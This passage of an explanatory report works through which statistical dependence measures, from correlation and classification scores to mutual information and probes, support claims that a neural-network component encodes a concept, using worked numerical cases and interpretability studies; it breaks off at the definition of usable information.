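# Which Dependence Measures Reliably Show That a Network Component Encodes a Concept

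## Components, concepts and dependence scores

A dependence measure is a number that expresses how much knowing one variable changes what to expect of another. The best known is the correlation coefficient, which Francis Galton devised in the 1880s to study heredity and Karl Pearson later made precise (Tjøstheim, Otneim and Støve, *Statistical Dependence*, 2022). Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, now use such measures to link parts of a network to concepts. For example, a researcher notices that one number inside a network tends to rise on texts about chemical synthesis, computes a score for how closely the two go together, and reports that this part of the network "encodes" chemical synthesis. But two measures can give very different values on the same data, and even an undisputed value may support a much weaker claim than "encodes"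 suggests.

### Two lists of numbers

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of intermediate numbers. A component is any part of the network that produces one number, called its activation, for each input. The simplest component is a single neuron. Another is a direction in activation space, which is a weighted sum of many neurons. A third is a sparse autoencoder feature, one unit of an auxiliary network that researchers train to represent a layer's activations using a few active units. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats all of these alike because it counts any function from inputs to single numbers as a component. It excludes larger parts such as attention heads, which output vectors.

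A concept label, usually 0 or 1, records whether an input contains the concept. Labels may come from an existing dataset, paid raters, or another model's judgement, or from instructing a model to write texts that contain the concept. Running the network on the labelled inputs gives a list of activations as long as the list of labels. A dependence measure computes one number from these two lists, using no other information about the network.

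Oikarinen and colleagues rewrote the evaluation methods of 19 studies, each as a function of the same two lists. Some of these studies showed crowd workers the images that activated a neuron most, while others had a language model predict activations from a written description.

Researchers also have to choose the inputs. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, studies neurons in a code-writing model and points out that a neuron's response to a "for" loop varies with the names, nesting and length of the surrounding code. The response is therefore a distribution over some population of inputs. Hand-written prompts fix every feature of that population implicitly, while a sample of real text leaves them all uncontrolled. Wilam proposes writing down the rates at which every surrounding factor varies, generating two sets of prompts from that list, and measuring how much the results differ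 between the sets.

The choice of inputs also sets the prevalence, the share of inputs that contain the concept. If a researcher gathers 5,000 texts with the concept and 5,000 without it, the prevalence is one half. In ordinary use it might be one in a hundred, or far less. Some scores change a lot between those two settings even though the component has not changed.

### Four cases

Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts contain a concept, so its prevalence is 1%. A component has an activation of 1 when it fires and 0 when it does not.

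| Case | On the 100 texts with the concept | On the 9,900 texts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | fires on 80 | fires on 99 |
| Topic component | fires on all 100 | fires on 900, all about the same subject |
| Signed component | +1 on 50, −1 on the other 50 | 0 on all |
| Hidden pair | the two units always differ | the two units always agree |

The detector is roughly what people mean when they say that a neuron has found a concept, yet it misses a fifth of the cases. Some real components miss more. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability. They had a language model write new texts resembling those that activated each feature. For 82 of the features, at most half of the new texts produced any activation, and for 23, at most a fifth did. Poor new texts did not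 seem to be the cause, since human raters judged 79% of those that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for genuine examples.

The topic component responds to something broader than the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues give the simpler example of a neuron that fires on pictures of both dogs and cats. It will fire on every dog, so a researcher who has only the label "dog" may well conclude that it is a dog neuron.

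The concept pushes the signed component's activation away from zero, up in half the cases and down in the other half. This is an extreme case, but negative responses do occur. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) shows neurons whose activations are negative on one language and positive on the rest. A score based on how often each neuron's activation exceeds zero misses them.

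In the hidden pair, one unit is a coin flip and the other equals that flip, reversed whenever the concept is present. Neither unit alone carries any information about the concept, but together they determine it completely. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, use the established term "synergy" for information available only from parts taken together. Pure synergy like this is a textbook construction. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a looser case, in which a signal for clause and sentence boundaries is spread over 21 units, none of which reproduces it. In the deep layers of that model, though, the best single unit still correlated with such signals at 0.4 to 0.7.

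### Independence

Two events are independent when the probability that both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities. A component is independent of a concept when its activations have the same distribution on texts with the concept as on texts without it, so knowing the activation does not change the probability that the concept is present.

The detector fires on 179 of the 10,000 texts. If it were independent of the concept, about two of those would be among the 100 texts that contain the concept, but 80 are. The topic component would fire on ten of those 100 texts under independence, but it fires on all of them. The signed component shows why the definition uses whole distributions: its average activation is zero both with and without the concept, yet its activation determines the label. Each unit of the hidden pair takes its two values with equal probability in both groups,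 so it is independent of the concept, and no dependence measure can find the pair by testing one component at a time.

### Four claims behind one word

Dependence, in the sense just given, is the weakest thing researchers mean by "encodes". Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, adopt it as their definition: a representation encodes a quantity when the mutual information between the two, meaning the average reduction in uncertainty about one from learning the other, exceeds some threshold. This definition is clear but very permissive, and the topic component easily satisfies it. Su and Zhang note that in their own data, from a benchmark of drone videos, any non-trivial correlation is enough when the threshold is zero.

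A stronger claim is that the component tracks this concept and not a related one. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a brain response that differs between ripe and unripe apples. If the ripe apples are also red, the response might track only colour. Researchers can test this by holding colour fixed, using apples that stay green when ripe, and seeing whether the response still varies with ripeness. The same check rules out the topic component if its 1,000 texts are all the texts on their subject. Within that subject the component always fires, so it carries no information about which texts contain the concept. The check can rule out only the alternative explanations that researchers think to include.

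Knauer and Rodner (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026) try to build this second claim into the score. They ranked the neurons of TabPFN, a network for tabular data, by mutual information with diagnostic codes in hospital records, and then computed how specific each neuron's high ranking was to a single code. On that basis, they write that one neuron "may potentially encode" signs of a chest injury from a transport accident. They note that their selectivity score covers only the codes on their list.

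Another claim is that someone could read the concept from the component alone. A reader who ignores the sign recovers every label from the signed component, while one who looks only for high activations finds half the texts that contain the concept. When the topic component fires, the concept is absent nine times out of ten. Su and Zhang prove with a small example that dependence does not guarantee readability. The square of a number depends on the number, but nobody can tell from the square whether the number was positive or negative. The usual evidence for readability is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the label from activations. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe the habit of reporting a probe's success as "the model encodes c".

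Joshi and colleagues would reserve "encodes" for cases where the network uses the information, a stronger condition still. In their worked example, activations that predict whether a model will refuse a request show that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. Two lists of numbers cannot settle that question, because they contain nothing about what happens later in the network. Settling it requires an intervention, such as steering, in which the researcher changes the activation during a run and observes the result. Philosophers add further conditions. Harding requires that the network use the information and that the activations could in principle get the property wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out Harding's criteria and partly rejects them. On Harding's view, the 20 texts on which the detector did not activate might count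 as mistakes about the concept, whereas a dependence score reflects them only as a weaker association.

The four claims are ordered by how much one has to show, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. In networks that count objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports places where probes recover little about the count, yet changing the activations still flips the answer.

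### The true value, the estimate and the test

A dependence measure has a true value, defined over the whole population of inputs, and an estimator approximates that value from a finite sample. Even someone who cares only about dependence therefore gets an estimate that may differ from the value they want. For correlation, statisticians write ρ for the true value and *r* for the estimate, but much interpretability writing uses one name for both.

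The counts in the table above represent exact proportions, so a reader can calculate the true values by hand. Suppose a researcher actually flips the coins for the hidden pair. Among the 100 texts with the concept, the first unit comes up 1 exactly 50 times in only about 8% of such experiments. The two groups will nearly always differ a little, so the estimated dependence will differ from zero even though the true value is zero. If a measure cannot go below zero, as with mutual information, these chance differences can only raise the estimate above zero. The estimator is therefore biased, meaning that its average result differs from the true value.

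A few outliers can also distort an estimate. Tjøstheim and colleagues simulated 500 observations with a true correlation of −0.5 and got an estimate of −0.53. Adding three outliers moved it to −0.36. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports similar instability in methods much more complex than simple scores. Small changes in the input data led standard methods to pick out very different sets of components as responsible for the same behaviour.

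A test of independence estimates how often a score at least as large as the observed one would occur if the component and the concept were independent. One way to do this is to shuffle the labels many times and recompute the score each time. The test does not measure how strong the dependence is. Suppose a weaker version of the detector fires on 5 of the 100 texts with the concept and on the same 99 texts without it. Shuffled labels would produce five or more hits only about four times in a thousand, so the dependence is significant by any ordinary standard, even though the component misses 95 of the 100 texts with the concept.

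A negative result is just as easy to overinterpret. Su and Zhang list three explanations for a probe that finds nothing: the information may be absent, the probe may not be powerful enough to extract it, or there may be too few examples to detect an effect of the size present. In their study, the largest positive correlation on held-out data was 0.08, but they calculated that their sample could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more. The test could therefore have missed a wide range of weaker but real dependence.

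### What to ask of a measure

In 1959 the mathematician Alfréd Rényi listed seven properties that an ideal dependence measure should have. Correlation has two of them, by Tjøstheim and colleagues' count. Maximal correlation, the highest correlation obtainable by transforming both variables in any way, has all seven but is generally difficult to compute. A shorter list of properties is enough for work on components and concepts.

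A dependence measure should be zero only when the two variables are independent. Correlation doesn't meet this requirement, since it can be zero when one variable is the square of the other, and also for the signed component.

A dependence score should also mean the same thing from one pair to the next, so that 0.4 for one component and 0.4 for another indicate about equally strong relationships. This is difficult because people disagree about what the strongest possible relationship is. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, call two events perfectly dependent when the rarer one never happens without the other. By that definition the topic component depends perfectly on the concept, although 900 of its 1,000 firings are on texts that lack it. Pohle and colleagues distinguish this from equality, which requires the two events always to occur together,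 and they argue that correlation between two 0/1 variables measures closeness to equality. Equality seems the better standard for finding a detector, but it can badly understate the relationship when the question is only whether information is present. In their example from the Leicester smallpox epidemic of 1892–93, 197 of 199 vaccinated patients recovered, compared with 139 of 158 unvaccinated ones. The correlation is 0.23, while two measures that respect their definition of perfect dependence give 0.83 and 0.86.

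Small bias is a desirable property of the estimator. It matters most when a researcher compares concepts of different prevalence, because 100 positive examples give a much less accurate estimate of a distribution than 5,000 do.

Last, the score should make sense when the concept is rare. Accuracy, the share of texts on which firing agrees with the label, does not meet this requirement. The detector is right on 9,881 of the 10,000 texts, so its accuracy is lower than that of a component that never fires, which is right on 9,900.

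## Correlation and classification scores

Unlike accuracy, Pearson correlation gives no credit to a component that never fires. It measures how far two quantities vary together, relative to how much each varies on its own:

correlation = covariance of activation and label / (SD of activation × SD of label)

SD is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a value from the average. Covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages. The correlation lies between −1 and +1, and doubling every activation or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it.

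### A rescaled difference between two averages

With a 0/1 label the formula becomes much simpler. Let p be the prevalence, m₁ the average activation on texts with the concept and m₀ the average on texts without it. Activation times label is zero wherever the concept is absent, so the average product is p × m₁. The average label is p, and the average activation is p × m₁ + (1−p) × m₀. Subtracting the product of these averages from the average product leaves a covariance of p(1−p)(m₁ − m₀). The label's standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so

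correlation = (m₁ − m₀) × √(p(1−p)) / SD of activation

*When Effect Sizes Disagree* (McGrath and Meyer, 2006), a paper on measuring effects in psychology, gives this form. Some researchers report the mean difference, m₁ − m₀, by itself. It depends on the units of the activation, so it isn't a fair way to compare a component whose activations reach 50 with one whose activations reach 1. Dividing by the standard deviation within the two groups removes the units and gives the standardised mean difference, which psychologists call *d*.

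The F-statistic compares the variance between the two groups with the variance within them. For N texts, it equals (N − 2) × correlation² / (1 − correlation²), so on a fixed set of texts it ranks components in the same order as the absolute correlation. With ten times as many texts and the same correlation, F would be about ten times larger. A large F is therefore evidence that a difference exists, not that the difference is large.

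### Components that fire or stay silent

If the activation is also 0 or 1, m₁ is the hit rate, the share of texts with the concept on which the component fires. Likewise m₀ is the false alarm rate, the share of texts without the concept on which it fires. With r for the overall firing rate (not the estimated correlation, which shares the letter), the standard deviation of the activation is √(r(1−r)), and so

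correlation = (hit rate − false alarm rate) × √( p(1−p) / (r(1−r)) )

The detector has a hit rate of 0.80, a false alarm rate of 0.01 and a firing rate of 0.0179. Its correlation is 0.79 × 0.75 = 0.59. The topic component has a hit rate of 1 and a false alarm rate of 0.091, but it fires on a tenth of all texts, so its correlation is 0.91 × 0.33 = 0.30. No component that fires that often could have a higher correlation at this prevalence. The F-statistics are about 5,400 for the detector and 1,000 for the topic component.

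Prevalence enters the formula twice, directly through p and indirectly through the firing rate. Here are the correlations for the same two components when only the mix of texts changes:

| Share of texts with the concept | Detector | Topic component |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The order of the two components reverses when about a quarter of the texts contain the concept. In a balanced set of 10,000 texts, the detector misses 1,000 texts with the concept and raises only 50 false alarms, so its misses lower its correlation more than its false alarms do. The topic component misses no texts with the concept. As the concept gets rarer, there are fewer hits and more texts that can cause false alarms, so more of the variation in firing is unrelated to the concept. A correlation from a balanced test set is therefore a poor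 guide to ordinary use, and correlations for two concepts of different prevalence are not directly comparable.

McGrath and Meyer show the same effect with *d* held at 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large. The correlation is 0.37 when the two groups are equal in size and 0.11 when one group makes up 2% of the sample. They don't regard this as a defect, because schizophrenia is harder to predict in a population where 1% of people have it than in a sample where half do, and a researcher may want a measure that reflects that difficulty. They describe *d* as insensitive to prevalence, which requires the activations to be equally spread out in both groups. The detector's activations vary far more on texts with the concept, so its *d* falls from 7.4 at 1% prevalence to 2.7 at 50%.

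### Classification scores

Other scores evaluate the component as a classifier by counting its successes and errors. Precision is the share of firings that occur on texts with the concept, and it leaves out texts with the concept where the component did not fire. Recall is another name for the hit rate, and it leaves out false alarms, so a component that always fires has perfect recall. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of texts with both a firing and the concept by the number with at least one of the two, which leaves out every text with neither. The F1 score is also common and always ranks components in the same order as IoU.

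Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the activation, which is the reverse of the convention used here, so the terms are swapped: their "recall" is what this report calls precision, and their "precision" is what it calls recall.

These scores need a threshold above which a component counts as firing. Two others use every threshold. AUC is the chance that a random text with the concept has a higher activation than a random text without it, counting a tie as half. It is unaffected by the concept's prevalence or the size of the gap between activations. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision as the threshold is lowered step by step, with each step weighted by the recall it adds. It is also unaffected by the size of the gaps, and by the order of any texts ranked below the last one that contains the concept.

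| Score | Detector | Topic component | Signed component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 0.895 | 0.955 | 0.5 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

For precision, recall and IoU, the signed component counts as firing when its activation is above zero.

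AUC ranks the topic component above the detector, whereas correlation and precision rank it well below. For a component that either fires or stays silent, AUC is ½ + (hit rate − false alarm rate)/2. The topic component's 900 false alarms outnumber its hits nine to one, but they lower its AUC only slightly because they are just 9% of the 9,900 texts without the concept. This ranking is appropriate for choosing a first filter, where a miss is serious and a second check can catch false alarms. It doesn't support the claim that the component responds to this concept in particular, because a component can have a high AUC for a rare concept even when nearly all the texts it fires on lack that concept.

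### Responses in both directions

The signed component has a correlation of 0 and an AUC of 0.5, the same values a component unrelated to the concept would have. The correlation is 0 because the 50 activations of +1 and the 50 of −1 average to 0. The AUC is 0.5 because half the texts with the concept rank above all the texts without it, and half rank below them.

If a component takes only the values 0 and 1, zero correlation with the label means that its hit rate equals its false alarm rate, so the component and the label are independent. Zero correlation also implies independence for two jointly Gaussian variables, as Tjøstheim and colleagues explain, but an activation and a 0/1 label are never jointly Gaussian. For graded or signed activations, zero correlation means only that the average activation is the same for both label values.

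Spearman correlation is also zero for the signed component. It is the Pearson correlation of the values' ranks, so it ignores the distances between values. Tjøstheim and colleagues simulated 500 points in which one variable was the square of the other plus noise, and got a Pearson correlation of −0.001 and a Spearman correlation of −0.03.

A researcher who suspects the problem can easily fix it by taking the absolute value of the signed component's activation, which raises its correlation to 1. Setting the negative values to zero removes half the signal but still raises the correlation to 0.71. However, a researcher who screens thousands of components by correlation would have discarded this one before examining it.

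### Graded activations, outliers and sparsity

Real activations usually vary in strength, and variation within each group lowers the correlation. Suppose the detector's activation on one text with the concept is 20 instead of 1. The correlation drops from 0.59 to 0.41, even though this strong response is correct. If the activation of 20 is instead on one of the false alarms, the correlation drops to 0.33. AUC and Spearman correlation hardly change in either case. The three outliers that distorted Pearson correlation in the simulation by Tjøstheim and colleagues changed Spearman correlation only from −0.52 to −0.49.

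If the activations follow a bell curve, their correlation with a 0/1 label also cannot exceed about 0.8, even when half the texts have the concept. At 1% prevalence the limit is 0.27, which a component reaches only if its 100 highest activations fall on exactly the 100 texts with the concept, giving it an AUC of 1. A correlation of 0.25 could therefore come from a component that ranks the texts almost perfectly or from one with a great many false alarms.

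Spearman correlation has a different weakness with sparse components, which are inactive on most inputs. If the detector's inactive values are all exactly zero, those texts share one rank, and its Spearman and Pearson correlations are equal. If tiny random values replace the zeros, Pearson correlation stays at 0.59, but Spearman correlation falls to about 0.14 because it now depends mostly on the random order of the roughly 9,800 texts on which the detector is inactive. With the same noise, even a perfect detector would have a Spearman correlation of only 0.17.

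Sparsity also makes sampling harder. More than a third of random samples of 100 texts from the running example would contain no text with the concept, so the correlation in those samples would be undefined.

### What Pearson correlation assumes

Pearson correlation is defined for any two variables that have finite variance and are not constant. It does not require linearity or normal distributions, although textbooks often list these as assumptions. When the relationship is curved, the correlation still measures the linear part.

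The usual confidence intervals require further assumptions. If the 10,000 texts were a random sample, the textbook formula for normal data would put the detector's correlation between 0.58 and 0.61 with 95% confidence. But the estimate depends on 80 hits, 20 misses and 99 false alarms, and chance variation in those counts gives an interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.66, five times as wide. The usual test for zero correlation is safer, because in large enough samples its false positive rate is about right for independent variables with most distributions. Both the interval and the test also assume that the observations are independent, which is rarely true of neighbouring words in the same text.

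### Correlation as a grade for explanations

Network Dissection (2017), an early automated method for naming neurons, matched neurons in image models to concepts by intersection over union (IoU). *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used correlation instead. GPT-4 was shown passages on which a GPT-2 neuron fired strongly and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then predicted the neuron's activations on other text from the explanation alone, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), explains that this score was a less compute-intensive substitute for replacing the real activations with the predicted ones and measuring the change in the network's output.

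OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations might fail on unfamiliar text, since they were "simply describing a correlation".

Because neurons fire rarely, Bills and colleagues also computed scores on a mixture of top-activating and random passages. This can hide a component's failures to fire on the concept. Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts contain the concept, and a component fires on 5 of those and on nothing else. Its correlation with the concept is 0.22 over all the texts, but about 0.99 if half the sample comes from its firings and half is random. Oikarinen and colleagues blame this kind of sampling for the poor results of a later audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). The audit covered the 0.6% of neurons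 that GPT-4 had rated best explained. When an explanation predicted that its neuron would fire, the neuron did so only 64% of the time. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) recounts that researchers nonetheless went on to use a similar approach for sparse autoencoder features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

Earlier human studies mostly tested whether an explanation fitted a neuron's top-activating images, which measures only precision. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had raters label images to estimate the correlation over the whole dataset. Labelling every image would have cost about $600 per neuron-explanation pair, so they used a cheaper model to pick the images likely to matter most, then reweighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

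The raters were also wrong about 13% of the time. At that error rate, a single rater in the running example would correctly mark 87 texts as containing the concept and wrongly mark 1,287 more. Even a flawless component would have a correlation of only 0.21 with those labels. The researchers reduced the problem by combining several ratings with the cheaper model's estimate. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a later version of the study, evaluated 1,000 pairings for $2,160, and the best explanation method averaged only about 0.2. The researchers conclude that either explanations need to improve or models need to become more interpretable, but remaining label errors and the ceiling on graded activations could also explain part of the low score.

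## Mutual information and what a probe can extract

Mutual information depends on whole distributions and not only on averages, so it detects the signed component, which correlation misses. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 to study communication. It is defined in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

### Entropy and a 2×2 table

An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so rare outcomes carry more. Entropy is the average surprise:

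H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

In the running example, the concept is present with probability 0.01 and absent with probability 0.99. Its presence carries 6.64 bits and its absence 0.0145 bits, so the label's entropy is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.081 bits per text. This is far less than the 1 bit of a fair coin because a guess of "absent" is nearly always right.

Mutual information is the average amount by which the activation A reduces this uncertainty:

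I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y | A) is the label's entropy within each group of texts that share an activation, averaged over the groups. The detector fires on 179 texts, of which 80, nearly half, contain the concept, so the label's entropy there is 0.992 bits. It does not fire on the other 9,821 texts, of which 20 contain the concept, so the entropy there is 0.021 bits. The weighted average is 0.0179 × 0.992 + 0.9821 × 0.021 = 0.039 bits, so the mutual information between the detector and the label is 0.081 − 0.039 = 0.042 bits.

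Summing P(a, y) × log₂[P(a, y) / (P(a)P(y))] over the cells of the table gives the same number. Here P(a, y) is a cell's share of the table, and P(a)P(y) is the share expected under independence.

| Detector | Share of texts | Share if independent | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires, concept present | 0.0080 | 0.0002 | +0.0439 |
| Fires, concept absent | 0.0099 | 0.0177 | −0.0083 |
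| Silent, concept present | 0.0020 | 0.0098 | −0.0046 |
| Silent, concept absent | 0.9801 | 0.9723 | +0.0113 |

The topic component fires on 1,000 texts, and a tenth of them contain the concept, which leaves 0.469 bits of entropy in that group. The concept never appears in the other 9,000 texts, so they leave none. The remaining entropy is 0.1 × 0.469 = 0.047 bits, so the component carries 0.081 − 0.047 = 0.034 bits. That is four fifths of the detector's figure, although the topic component's correlation was only half as large, because mutual information also counts ruling out the concept on those 9,000 texts. The signed component carries all 0.081 bits. Neither half of the hidden pair carries any information alone, but together they carry all 0.081 bits.

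### Three properties

Mutual information is zero only when the two variables are independent. For any other pair it is positive, whatever the shape of the relationship.

Mutual information also stays the same under any reversible relabelling. If a researcher inverts the detector, so that it is silent where it used to fire, the correlation changes sign but the mutual information remains 0.042 bits. The researcher therefore can't tell from the score whether firing indicates that the concept is present or absent.

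The third property is the data processing inequality, which means that no further computation on an activation can raise its mutual information with the label. Let B be any function of A. Since A determines B, H(Y | A) = H(Y | A, B). Learning A after B can only split the groups that share a value of B into finer ones. The average drop in entropy from this split is a mutual information, which is never negative, so H(Y | A, B) ≤ H(Y | B). Therefore H(Y | A) ≤ H(Y | B), and subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives I(B; Y) ≤ I(A; Y).

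Setting the signed component's negative values to zero raises its correlation from 0 to 0.71 but cuts its mutual information from 0.081 to 0.035 bits. In an ordinary feedforward network, each layer is a function of the one before, so information about a label cannot rise with depth.

### Normalised versions

The detector's mutual information of 0.042 bits is hard to interpret without knowing that the maximum is 0.081 bits, the label's entropy. Dividing by that entropy gives 0.52 for the detector, 0.42 for the topic component and 1 for the signed component. Many researchers divide instead by the average of the two variables' entropies, which gives 0.40, 0.12 and 0.94. In *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) object to using the average because it depends on the candidate labels as well as the true ones.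 They recommend dividing by the entropy of the true labels alone.

That seems right when the question is how much of the label one could recover. The signed component determines the label, and it scores 0.94 rather than 1 only because its sign also varies. But penalizing the topic component for its unrelated firings is arguably appropriate when the claim is that a component responds to this concept in particular. Neither version removes the effect of prevalence. In a balanced set, the share of label entropy rises to 0.57 for the detector and 0.77 for the topic component, which reverses their order.

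*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) presents a tool that computes normalised mutual information for every pair of neuron and concept, again on TabPFN and hospital records. One first-layer neuron scored highly for disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance. It scored 0.12 lower for volume depletion, which the network's input groups with those disorders.

### The infinite-precision problem

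When activations are real numbers, a single neuron can have the maximum possible mutual information with any labels on a finite set of texts, even labels assigned by coin flips. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Two different inputs give the same sum only if the weights satisfy one exact equation, which random weights do with probability zero. An invertible activation function such as tanh keeps the sums distinct, so every text can have its own activation. A lookup table from activations to texts then recovers any label, so the neuron's mutual information with the label equals the label's entropy, which is the maximum.

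Jerdee and colleagues describe the same failure when mutual information is used to compare groupings. An algorithm that puts every object in its own group has learned nothing, yet its grouping has the highest possible mutual information with any true grouping.

Components that are exactly zero on most inputs only partly avoid this problem. Suppose the detector's firings vary slightly in strength for reasons unrelated to the concept, so that each of the 179 texts has a different activation. Its mutual information with the concept rises from 0.042 to 0.060 bits. The same change raises the topic component's from 0.034 to the maximum of 0.081 bits, well above the detector's, although the component is no better a sign of the concept than before.

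The conclusion is more general for a whole layer, which holds exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself if no two sentences share the same vectors. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) makes this argument for BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. The vectors are computed from the sentence, so by the data processing inequality they can't hold more information about its grammar than the sentence does. If they are unique to that sentence, it can in principle be reconstructed from them, so the inequality also applies in reverse and the two amounts must be equal. The paper concludes that if encoding is defined by mutual information, the search for syntax in BERT is "nonsensical", since the answer is known beforehand. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it would apply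 equally to a network with random weights, provided its vectors were also unique.

Later work supports their assumption. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of it for transformers that generate text. They showed that, with probability one, different prompts give different internal states at the last token. They also compared every pair among 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two prompts with the same state. Their algorithm recovered all the 20-token test prompts exactly from the states at every position of a single layer of GPT-2 Small.

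Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a failed probe doesn't mean the information is missing. Su and Zhang had listed missing information as one of three explanations for such a failure. That explanation doesn't apply when the probe reads the full last-token state and the text determines the label, but in that case there is also little reason to ask whether the information is there.

### Reading activations in bins

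One response is to read the activations less precisely by sorting them into a limited number of bins. A long dispute over the information-bottleneck theory of deep learning centred on this step. In 2017 Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the layers of a small tanh network first gained information about the input during training and then lost some of it. They suggested that this loss, which they called compression, helps networks to generalise. They estimated the information by dividing each neuron's output range into 30 bins.

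In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise. They found no compression with 100 bins. They attributed the difference to growing weights, which push tanh activations towards −1 and 1, where they pile up in the two outermost bins. They also pointed out that the network itself does not bin its activations. Without added noise, the true mutual information between a continuous input and a neuron's activation is generally infinite.

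Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues showed in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the measured rise and fall tracked how tightly the activations clustered. It could not be a change in mutual information, because the original experiment had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the true mutual information was 12 bits throughout training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had at first replied that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review that Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote, accepts that binning in effect measures clustering.

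The original finding was at least partly real, however. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, trained networks whose activations could take only a few values, which let them compute the mutual information exactly. They found compression in the last hidden layer of tanh networks but not in any hidden layer of ReLU networks.

Most of this dispute concerned information about the input. Information about a concept label is less problematic because it can't exceed the label's entropy, and *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) considers it reasonable to estimate. But the estimate still depends on the bins. For the detector, it is 0.042 bits if all the graded firings share one bin and 0.060 if each has its own. Coarse bins don't help much with a whole layer. When Goldfeld and colleagues gave each neuron of an image classifier only two bins,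 nearly all of 10,000 images still produced a unique pattern. Relying on the finite precision of 32-bit numbers doesn't help either, because one such number can distinguish about four billion inputs.

### A probe gives a lower bound

Coarse bins are a crude way of limiting what a reader of the activations can do. A probe makes the limit explicit. Given an activation a, it outputs a probability q(y | a) for each label, and its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(y | a) over texts with known labels. Writing P(y | a) for the true probability, one can split this average in two:

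cross-entropy = H(Y | A) + average of log₂[P(y | a) / q(y | a)]

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. The cross-entropy is therefore at least H(Y | A), and it follows that

H(Y) − cross-entropy ≤ I(A; Y)

A probe on the detector reaches the full 0.042 bits if it outputs 44.7% when the detector fires and 0.2% when it is silent. An overconfident probe that outputs 90% and 0.2% has a cross-entropy of 0.055 bits, so the bound is only 0.026 bits. If a researcher trains the probe on a balanced set and applies it at 1% prevalence without adjustment, its probabilities are so far off that the bound falls to −0.25 bits. The bound is still valid, but it is useless, and the problem is the probe rather than the component.

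The probe must be evaluated on texts it did not train on. A flexible probe can memorise its training labels, so its cross-entropy on the training texts is not evidence about the component. Even on held-out texts, the bound holds for the true average but can fail on a given sample. Most software reports cross-entropy in nats, and multiplying by 1.44 converts it to bits.

Since every probe gives a lower bound on mutual information, Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. This contradicted the usual advice to keep probes simple so that good performance reflects the representation and not the probe's own learning. Their argument is strong if the aim is to estimate mutual information.

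Their experiments show how loose the bound can be. For eleven languages, they trained probes to predict parts of speech from BERT's vectors and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Under their uniqueness assumption, BERT's vectors identify the word, so they hold at least as much information as fastText's. Yet for Turkish, the remaining entropy in part of speech was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, and BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. The probes could not learn from the available data to extract the information that was there in principle. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that future work should measure ease of extraction.

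### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned the limited reader into a definition. They start with a set V of permitted probes, such as all linear ones. Usable information is the fall in the best achievable cross-entropy when those probes may see the activation:

I_V(A → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | A)

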